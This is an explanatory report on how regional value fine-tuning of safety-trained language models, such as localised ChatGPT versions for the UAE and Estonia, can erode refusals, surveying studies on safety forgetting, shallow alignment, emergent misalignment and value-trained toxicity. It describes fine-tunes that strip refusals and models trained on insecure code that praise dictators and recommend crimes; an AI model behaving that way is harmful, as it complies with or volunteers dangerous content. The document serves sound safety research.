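# Regional value fine-tuning of safety-trained language models: forgetting, interference and merging

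## How regional fine-tunes are layered on a safety-trained model

Regional value fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model so that its answers reflect the norms, values or legal limits of a particular country or culture. The model's developer has normally already trained it to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones, such as how to make a nerve agent or track a former partner's phone. Regional training changes the same weights that store the results of this earlier training. The people doing it usually don't intend to change the refusals, but whether the refusals survive has to be tested. This matters in practice because governments have started asking for such models.

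### The Emirati and Estonian versions of ChatGPT

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the country. Training a new model for one country would cost too much, so OpenAI adjusts a finished one through post-training, which is any training that follows the initial training on a huge amount of text.

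By November 2026 the partnership had spread well beyond one chatbot. In *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, agreed to spend five years putting OpenAI's models into Emirati public offices, companies and classrooms. Another deal from the same day covers a pilot in which officials use the models to check applications against Abu Dhabi's regulations, and which is already running on food imports. The government there has put its rules into a form that AI systems can read, and officials can trace each assessment back to a rule. It is unclear whether the tuned chatbot itself has gone into service.

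More is known about Estonia. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day as Albergotti's story, describes a pilot of a localised ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI also limits what localisation may change, including the balance of facts. The app, Iti, is part of a national programme called AI Leap. It replies only in Estonian outside language lessons, and if a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that the programme continuously tests the app against 19 behavioural criteria from Estonian educational psychologists.

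Students got Iti in late January 2026, and by March about 7,700 of the roughly 20,000 in the two grades concerned had activated accounts. In September the programme expanded to vocational and basic schools, though basic-school pupils cannot use the app yet, as Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) explains. Early reviews are lukewarm. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own education report, gives a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents, with no measurements of learning so far.

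Olson wrote in *AI should be asking your kids more questions* (December 2025) that Estonian scientists wanted to retrain the model behind Iti on conversations with students and also give it new instructions. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes a team that keeps refining the system instructions in response to feedback. System instructions are text placed at the start of each conversation, and removing them restores the model's earlier behaviour. Of the two methods, only retraining can make the model forget, because it changes the weights. "Localised" can refer to either method, and it is unclear how much each contributes to Iti's behaviour.

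Ethicists at the University of Tartu spent the first half of 2026 on a risk analysis of the programme, which AI Leap commissioned and summarises on its website. One of its 12 risks is "value drift", the risk that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. This concern is about values that come from the foreign base model. The same app could also have the opposite problem, which a safety researcher would worry about, that local retraining removes some of the base model's safety training.

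### Five layers of training

A regional model is the product of several rounds of training, each starting from the weights that the previous round left behind. In the textbook order they are:

1. Pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. At this stage it continues text and does little else. Given a question about the capital of Estonia, it may well produce four more quiz questions.
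2. Instruction tuning. Developers train it on requests paired with good answers, and it starts to behave like an assistant.
3. Base safety training. Developers add harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with proper answers so that the model does not simply refuse everything in sight.
4. Language adaptation. Somebody, often a different organisation by now, trains it on more text or more conversations in a language it handles poorly.
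5. The regional value fine-tune, on data that encodes a country's norms or rules.

Real projects vary this order. Developers who start language adaptation from raw pretrained weights have no safety training to damage, but they must do all of it themselves. If they start from the finished assistant instead, they inherit its refusals but may weaken them. Instruction tuning and safety training also tend to overlap, so the second and third layers are separated here mainly to make the process easier to explain.

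In Southeast Asia, several organisations may train a model in turn. Singapore's SEA-LION project continues pretraining existing open models on data from 13 regional languages, then fine-tunes them for the region. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Applying one fine-tune after another in this way is called stacking. An Indonesian ministry that uses the result depends on decisions by at least three organisations, the first of which may be a Chinese or American company unaware of the project. Malaysia's ILMU has no such dependence because its makers trained it from scratch, at much greater expense.

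OpenAI has its own safety data and can mix some of it into an Emirati or Estonian training run. Teams that start from someone else's open model usually lack this option because they get the weights without the examples used to train refusals.

### How the weights change

Most of the experiments on this subject use supervised fine-tuning or preference training, often through a shortcut called LoRA.

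Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. Each example pairs a request x with a desired answer y, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable, token by token. It minimises the loss

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Take a wish of AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, who told GovInsider that a student in trouble should hear about Estonia's emergency number, 112, and local youth services, and not about 911. A training example for this would pair a distressed message with a reply in Estonian that gives the right number. If the model assigns "112" a probability of 0.2 at the crucial spot, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has pushed the probability up to 0.9, it adds 0.11. The sum has a term for every token in the training answers and no term at all for nerve agents. If a weight change that helps with "112" also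 happens to loosen a refusal, the loss will not register it.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request and a verdict on which is better. The most common recipe in academic work is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the model it started from, π_ref. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

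where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. For Iti, y⁺ might be the reply that asks what the essay on Greek gods is for, and y⁻ the reply that just writes the essay. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the finished essay. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

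In a regional fine-tune, DPO compares the new model with a frozen copy of the safety-trained model, but only on the requests in the training set. If those requests are all about homework, the comparison does nothing to keep the new model's answers about explosives close to the old model's.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns which numbers move, and it works with either kind of training. The original weight matrix W stays frozen while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

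W′ = W + BA

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two smaller trained matrices, BA, which in practice is multiplied by a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the original. An organisation can keep BA as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter, and switch it on only for users in one country, or it can add BA to W permanently. Many merging methods also work with the difference between tuned and original weights, which researchers call a task vector.

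LoRA keeps the original weights W frozen, but users interact with W′, which combines W with the adapter's update. An adapter with only 0.4% as many parameters as the original model can still change its behaviour substantially. Because W is frozen, removing the adapter restores the original model, including its refusals.

### Language, values and law

People use "regional adaptation" for three aims, and a model can meet any one of them while failing the others. One chatbot may speak fluent Emirati Arabic but give advice that reflects Californian values. Another may describe Estonian attitudes to privacy accurately, but only in English. A third may refuse everything that a local law prohibits without holding any recognisably local views.

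When OpenAI (2025) first offered governments a customised ChatGPT, it promised to localise it "in their language and for their culture", which combines two of these aims. The Emirati project covers all three, with its dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions.

Teams usually train for language on ordinary text and instruction sets (collections of requests with answers). They either write these in the target language or translate them from English. Translation is cheap, but it carries over the original's assumptions, so a translated Thai instruction set may contain many questions about American tax forms.

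Values are harder to write down, which is why many researchers use the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its national teams have surveyed samples of the public in more than a hundred countries, using a largely shared questionnaire. One question is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. To turn this into training data, a researcher puts the question in a prompt, names the country, and uses respondents' answers as the target.

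Fine-tuning on survey data requires choosing which answers to train on. If 620 of 1,000 respondents in some country choose "very careful", a model trained only on the majority answer learns to say "very careful" every time, which misrepresents the other 380. Training on the answers in proportion teaches the model the split, but a user who asks one question still gets one reply. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from talking with a worried parent, so a model may reproduce the survey well without its advice changing much.

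The survey's interviewers also ask people to rate how justifiable various acts are on a scale from 1 to 10. Recent lists include divorce and tax cheating as well as suicide, terrorism and a man beating his wife. Base safety training has already taught the model to refuse or answer carefully on several of these subjects. Fine-tuning on national averages therefore trains it on them again, even though everyone involved thinks of the project as cultural.

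Complying with local law requires a third kind of data. Staff turn a statute into a written policy, then write requests that fall under it, requests that fall just outside it, and the correct response to each. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. Because this kind of training deliberately adds refusals, it is the least likely of the three to look dangerous on a standard safety test and the most likely to block requests that people elsewhere would consider harmless.

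### Counting refusals

Researchers need two measures to detect these effects. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies, according to a judge, usually another language model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model refuses. A classic example of such a request is "How do I kill a Python process?", a programming question that resembles a harmful request because it contains the word "kill".

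Suppose a tester runs 200 requests of each kind through a model before and after a regional fine-tune. The last row is for a model that refuses every request.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine-tune | 10 of 200 | 5% | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| After the fine-tune | 30 of 200 | 15% | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |

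Fine-tuning made the model more likely to comply with both harmful and innocent requests, which is clear only when ASR and over-refusal are read together. Over-refusal alone would make the fine-tune look like an improvement, because the model has become more helpful with innocent questions. Similarly, the useless model in the last row would rank as the safest if ASR were the only measure.

Measured rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal both depend on who wrote the test and who marks it. A judge with poor Estonian may count a garbled answer as compliance, or miss a dangerous one. A test set from one country also reflects that country's idea of what is harmless. If Emirati law requires a refusal that the test treats as unnecessary, a model that refuses as required scores worse on over-refusal.

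### Forgetting and changes of policy

A change in attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that a model has forgotten its safety training. Safety forgetting is the loss of behaviour taught by base safety training, caused by later training that did not aim to remove it. Suppose a country has legalised home-grown cannabis, and a developer trains a model to answer questions about growing it. If the model then explains how to look after the plants, which it used to refuse to do, this is an intended change of policy. If it now also explains how to cook methamphetamine, it has forgotten some of its safety training. A test set about drugs in general would count both answers towards the ASR without distinguishing between them.

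To distinguish forgetting from intended change, a tester needs the old model's answers to the same requests and a policy written before the training began. The tester can then check whether each changed answer follows from the policy. Without a written policy, someone can afterwards pass off almost any lapse as cultural sensitivity, or call a politically motivated order to stop refusing "localisation". Forgetting is also defined without regard to whether the change was good, so a model that carries out a government's deliberate order to do something dreadful has not forgotten anything.

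"Forgetting" here refers to a model's behaviour. A model that stops refusing may still contain most of what it needs to refuse, but after the new training, requests no longer trigger it. If so, a small repair might bring the refusals back.

The first question is whether later training erases safety, particularly when its data are harmless and its purpose has nothing to do with refusals. The second is whether teaching a model one country's values distorts its picture of another's. This can happen only where regions share weights, as in a single model for all of Southeast Asia. An Emirati ChatGPT and an Estonian one on separate copies cannot affect each other, but each copy needs its own safety tests, repeated every time the base model changes. The third question is therefore whether developers can combine regional fine-tunes, by training on each region in sequence, merging their weights or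 keeping each region in its own adapter, and still have a model that refuses what it refused at the start.

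## Why harmless later training can weaken refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that training unrelated to refusals can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly was slightly less damaging.

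Qi and colleagues had followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2. Larger weight changes at each step, or smaller batches of examples, generally made the damage worse. Refusals weakened more consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a tester who asked only about weapons could have missed much of the damage. Qi and colleagues imagined a developer who builds a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. Estonia's situation with Iti is similar, although Alpaca and Dolly are general English datasets that were not designed to carry any country's values.

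### How large the effect is

Later work has confirmed the effect many times, but its size varies widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds. Every combination of model and dataset produced a more harmful model than the original. But with identical data and settings, one Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores, because models choose their words partly at random. A gap of a few points between two single runs is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

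Fraser and colleagues also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. This did far less harm than training on the answers in the data sets, so the mechanics of fine-tuning can't be the main problem, and something about the data sets' answers must matter.

The training method also matters a great deal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA on the same Alpaca examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each method.

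| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The full fine-tuning results are very poor, but those runs also damaged Llama's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, too low for anyone to deploy the model. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is more worrying because Llama complied with nearly half of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so a team that tested only general ability would probably have released it.

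### The first few words of an answer

Part of the explanation may be that refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because a refusal is the most natural continuation of that opening.

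Safety training can work by changing how a model begins its answers, while leaving the rest of its behaviour much the same. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained and pretrained models assign to the tokens in the same harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. They call this shallow alignment. Training on instruction data could easily disturb these openings, since nearly every answer in a dataset like Alpaca begins by carrying out the task.

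The paper's best evidence is an experiment showing that the first few tokens of a response mattered to Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Fine-tuning the model to summarise chat conversations raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, the same training raised ASR to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

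But the same summarising data moved Google's Gemma only from 1.8% to 2.0%, although Gemma opened 96.7% of its refusals with the same three words, "I am unable". A stock opening is evidently not enough to make a model fragile. Models also recognise harm well beyond the opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at that point clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was clearer the further into the answer the marker came. Shallowness may also be a product of current training methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats today's alignment as shallow, but reports that training a model to assess each request before answering spread the change over later tokens.

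### A few sensitive directions

Refusals may also depend on a small part of the weights. Wei and colleagues found that altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while altering a random 3% did almost nothing. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on their work. Other researchers have traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity (discussed in a later section). If safety is this concentrated, two updates of the same size could do very different amounts of damage.

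A standard approximation shows how. Let L be the safety loss, which is low when the model gives its refusals a high probability. Let θ be the list of all the weights before fine-tuning, and d the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Then, for a small d,

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the safety loss with respect to each weight at the starting point. The product g·d is positive when moving along the update initially raises the loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how fast those slopes change, and dᵀ is d written as a row. The second term measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along the update. Springer and colleagues consider a model whose safety loss is already at a minimum, so g is zero and only the curvature term remains.

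Take a model with just two weights. Suppose g = (0, 0) and

H = [200 0; 0 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. One fine-tune changes the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second alone, so d = (0.1, 0). The safety loss rises by ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1.0. Another fine-tune changes only the second weight, also by 0.1, and the loss rises by ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01. If the model gave its refusal a probability of 95% to begin with, the first fine-tune leaves it at about 35% and the second at about 94%.

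If the starting point were not quite optimal, with g = (0, 0.3), the fine-tune of the second weight would raise the loss by 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. A change of −0.1 to that weight would lower the loss by 0.02, making the model slightly safer.

This illustrates how such damage could arise, but it does not establish what happens in real models, which have billions of weights. The approximation also fails when an update is large, and a run that raises ASR from 6% to 75% has probably changed the weights far too much for it to hold.

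Guo and colleagues found some evidence for the uneven curvature. In their estimates, the steepest direction in each block of weights held 49% of the curvature for refusals on average, against 27% for science questions. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can drift into the steep directions even if it starts at right angles to them, because the curvature of the new task bends its path. They prove that, under their conditions, the damage at first grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by about 16. They call this inevitable, but their proof assumes a minimum strength for the bending, and they couldn't compute that strength for a real model.

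The researchers could compute only a simpler score for how far an update moves along the sensitive directions. The score mostly separated the damaging data sets from the ordinary ones in full fine-tuning of two small models, but it didn't with LoRA. This is a drawback for regional teams with modest budgets, which are likely to use LoRA.

Harmless examples can weaken refusals even when they don't push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones, though the damage is worse when they do. Many researchers had blamed this overlap, the g·d term. Guo and colleagues tested that explanation by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training. Its attack success rate (ASR) still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Under a different selection method, one version of the model did slightly worse after training on the low-conflict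 examples than after training on random ones.

Guo and colleagues propose instead that the model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers stop turning this into a refusal. In their tests, ten safety examples were enough to bring ASR back to 0% after a 100-example fine-tune. Without any retraining, starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut one model's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%, which fits well with shallow alignment. They also restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing by copying the final layer's state from the safe model. This result is weaker than it sounds. The final layer feeds straight into the choice of the next word, so replacing its state is almost the same as copying the safe model's answer.

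### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility to the quantities of data used in training. Developers pretrain a model on far more text than they later use for safety training. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compression program that must share limited capacity among its data sets. Training on a little new data worsens the fit to each older data set at a rate inversely proportional to that data set's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

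"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the effect of further fine-tuning on pretraining and alignment to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer spring, which represents alignment, stretches further. The paper calls the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity". Pretrained models resist alignment in the first place, and more deeply aligned models rebound faster when trained in the opposite direction.

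However, the theorem assumes that the model is trained on all the data sets together, while a real fine-tune comes after the others and never revisits their data. It also assumes particular statistical distributions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) recounts that the rebound experiments used negative data that opposed the alignment, which the Alpaca data doesn't do.

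Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. ASR rose to 85.7% for the lightly trained version and 59.6% for the heavily trained one, which is, if anything, evidence against rebound. The comparison doesn't refute rebound, because rebound concerns how fast refusals decline and these figures are end points. Still, the results give a developer worried about harmless fine-tuning little reason to hold back on safety training.

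### Which examples do the damage

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) expected a model to lose its safety training more easily if that training covered the same narrow range of material as the later task. They built their own safety-trained versions of Llama-2, using safety examples that the model represented as either similar or dissimilar to the task, and then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. With 5,000 safety examples, the similar version gave harmful replies 44.7% of the time and the dissimilar version 39.7%.

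Five points is a small difference, given how much Fraser and colleagues' scores varied with the seed alone. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than both, at 56.3%, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The largest gap Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, comes from runs that also mixed safety examples into the later training. More strikingly, they found that a cluster of Alpaca questions asking for lists did more damage than examples another team had selected for resembling harmful data. The list format is harmless in any country, and a regional data set may well use it often.

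A more recent method, described in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), scores each example separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The task vectors of these copies defined a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, it drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety one. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Testing only early in training would therefore have missed most of the decline.

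For a training example z, the risk score is

risk(z) = Σₘ (uₘ·Dₘ − uₘ·Sₘ).

Here uₘ is the change that one training step on z would make to the m-th block of weights, and Dₘ and Sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that block. All three are scaled to length one, so each product measures only how closely two directions align. If an example's update has a product of 0.12 with the danger direction and 0.02 with the safety direction in one block, that block adds 0.10 to the example's score. Wang and colleagues found that the scores ranked examples usefully across several models.

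However, the score is a first-order measure, so it leaves out the curvature that Springer and colleagues think is decisive. The danger direction is also questionable because it comes from training a model to answer requests directly. Training on Dolly also teaches a model to do this, so some of the drift may reflect ordinary answering rather than danger.

### Answering what the model used to refuse

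*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation most directly relevant to regional training. When a developer trains a model to stop refusing some harmless requests, the model may learn only that requests of that kind are acceptable, or it may learn to refuse fewer requests in general, including harmful ones.

One experiment used four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, each worded so that the model refused more of them than in the version before. The training answers were harmless and identical across versions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its answers to a separate set of harmful requests had average harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on the original wording, which the model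 had little reason to refuse, the score was 1.00.

However, a large shift from refusing to answering the training requests did not always weaken refusals elsewhere. If the odd requests shared an obvious surface feature, the model could learn an exception for that feature and keep refusing other requests. In two runs where the model initially refused more than 90% of the training requests, the attack success rate (ASR) ended at 5% with such a feature and 69% without one. These comparisons used one seed each, so small differences mean little, but this difference is far larger than the spread Fraser and colleagues found.

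Ordinary Alpaca data barely changed the models in these experiments, which seems to contradict Qi and colleagues' 2023 results. The training method probably explains some of the difference. *Safety Offset Learning* used LoRA with at most a few thousand examples, and Guo and colleagues also found little damage from LoRA on 100 examples. But Alpaca contains few requests that a model would refuse, and full fine-tuning on it can still badly damage refusals, so forgetting must have at least one cause besides learning to answer requests the model used to refuse.

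### Would a regional fine-tune do more harm than a coding one?

None of these teams trained a model on a region's values, so their explanations can only suggest what such training would do. Their explanations differ on whether the subject of the training data should matter.

| Explanation | Should regional data do more harm than code? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | No clear reason | How the training answers begin |
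| Sensitive directions | Unknown until someone measures | Where the update moves the weights |
| Elasticity | No | The relative amounts of data |
| Data similarity | Yes, if it resembles the safety data | Subject and format |
| Example-level drift | Unknown until someone scores the data | Each example's update |
| Safety offset learning | Yes, if the model used to refuse the requests | Earlier refusals and available shortcuts |

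Training on the World Values Survey differs from training on most coding exercises in two ways that could make it more likely to weaken refusals. The survey's questions on suicide and domestic violence resemble safety data. The original model may also decline to give an opinion, in which case the training replaces a refusal with an answer.

But survey questions also come in a rigid format, so a model could learn to give a number from 1 to 10 whenever it sees a questionnaire and otherwise behave as before. If the *Safety Offset Learning* account is right, training on free conversations in which people ask for advice about family honour, drugs or religion should be more likely to weaken refusals than training on the survey, even if both teach the same values. On the same account, regional fine-tuning on school timetables and polite forms of address should be no worse than fine-tuning on code.

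Training on code isn't reliably safe either. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to write database queries, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 15.4%. Training on maths problems raised it only to 3.3%. Yet in Springer and colleagues' full fine-tunes, maths damaged safety more than Alpaca or chat summaries did in a small Qwen model, and less than either did in a small Llama. The order can evidently reverse between base models, so a ranking of subjects by danger would not carry over from one to another.

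Several of these explanations could be true at once. Shallow alignment and Guo and colleagues' account of the last layers concern where refusals fail, while the work on similarity and earlier refusals concerns which data weaken them. The most plausible combination is that refusals depend on something fragile near the model's output, which training against refusals damages most. Elasticity adds the least to the explanation for harmless data. A regional team's training method may well matter more than its choice of data. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed Llama's ASR by 73 points in Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs, while similarity changed Hsiung and colleagues' result by five points.

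A direct test would fine-tune separate copies of one model on code, on uncontroversial regional material, and on regional answers to questions the model used to refuse. The data sets would need to be the same size and have answers of similar length, and each run would need to be repeated with several seeds. If only the models trained to answer previously refused questions lost their refusals, elasticity could not explain why.

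### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmful training data can cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the reported rate of misaligned replies was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

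A model that has forgotten its safety training complies with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may produce harmful content without being asked for it, which a test containing only harmful requests could miss.

Researchers disagree about what causes this misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, attributes it to forgetting, because the misaligned model gave harmful sentences probabilities close to those of the original pretrained model. Nadaf found that an instruction-tuned model already contained a pattern linked to reckless characters before any training on bad data. Blocking that pattern during such training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, and adding it to the model without that training produced misaligned answers. Loss of safety training alone does not easily explain these results. But Nadaf studied only one model, and blocking the pattern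 also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

Regional data written in good faith should carry little of this risk, but bad professional advice can carry much more. In Springer and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised a small Llama model's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.65 out of 5, while ordinary Alpaca data raised it to 1.76.

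## What training a model on values does to its safety

The fine-tunes in the previous section taught models to follow instructions, summarise chats or write code. A few research teams have trained models on values instead and then tested their safety. The two most detailed studies seem to contradict each other: training on values made a model's text more toxic in one, while training on values such as honesty made models refuse harmful requests more often in the other. Neither team used a whole country's values, but a regional team could easily adopt their methods.

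### Schwartz's ten values

Much of this work relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere share ten basic values but differ in how much each matters to them. The theory sorts the values into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought), stimulation (excitement and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
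| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (religious and cultural customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and nature) |

A value profile rates each of Schwartz's ten values, for example from 1 (not important) to 6 (very important). Some values conflict, so a person who puts tradition first often gives up some self-direction. The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey have both used Schwartz's values, so a regional team could average one country's answers and train a model on the resulting profile.

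### Toxic text from polite arguments

For *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 copies of Llama-2 7B, each on a different value profile. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes. Ten of these had a score of 6 for one value and 1 for all the others, and four had a score of 6 for a whole group of values and 1 for the rest. The other 140 profiles came from real people in the European Social Survey, but they were the ten respondents closest to each extreme, so these profiles are also far from typical.

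Each model was first trained with LoRA to write arguments about social issues that fitted its target profile, and then to state how much it agreed with statements about values. On a standard values questionnaire, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely than a model given the profile only in its prompt.

The main safety test used 3,000 sentence openings likely to lead to offensive endings. Each model completed every opening ten times. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one completion that scored 0.5 or more on an automatic toxicity scale. In a second test, models completed sentences about groups that people often disparage, and a classifier counted the negative completions.

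| Training | Toxicity probability | Negative completions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| None, but with a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Alpaca | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Dolly | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Values (average of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

An opening counts as toxic if at least one of its ten completions is toxic, so the toxicity probability is much higher than the share of completions that are toxic. If all openings were equally likely to produce toxic text, the rise from 17.0% to 30.9% would mean that the share of toxic completions doubled from about 2% to 4%. Offensive training text can't explain this increase, because only five of the more than 8,000 training samples scored above 50% for toxicity and none scored above 70%.

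Choi and colleagues conclude that the models write as a person with those values would. But only the value data consist of arguments about contentious issues, so training on them may simply have made the models' writing more quarrelsome. The study did not include a model trained on the same arguments regardless of their values, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Alpaca's low score may also be partly due to short answers, which leave less room for offensive content. In one published example, the models completed a sentence about a band. The untuned model added several lines of biography, the Alpaca model added three words, and the value-trained model wrote a long, profane passage.

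### Which values went with which risks

Choi and colleagues also gave the 154 models two collections of harmful requests, which together cover 25 categories. They then used regression to test whether models with a higher rating for a given value gave more harmful answers in a given category. They single out these correlations.

| Value | More harmful answers on | Fewer harmful answers on |
|---|---|---|
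| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
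| Security | | Financial advice |

Some of these correlations fit what psychologists have found in people, such as a link between hedonism and delinquency, but others don't. People who value conformity usually do little political activism, and Choi and colleagues admit they can't easily explain why universalism should go with deception. The table has 20 correlations out of a possible 250 (ten values times 25 categories), and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

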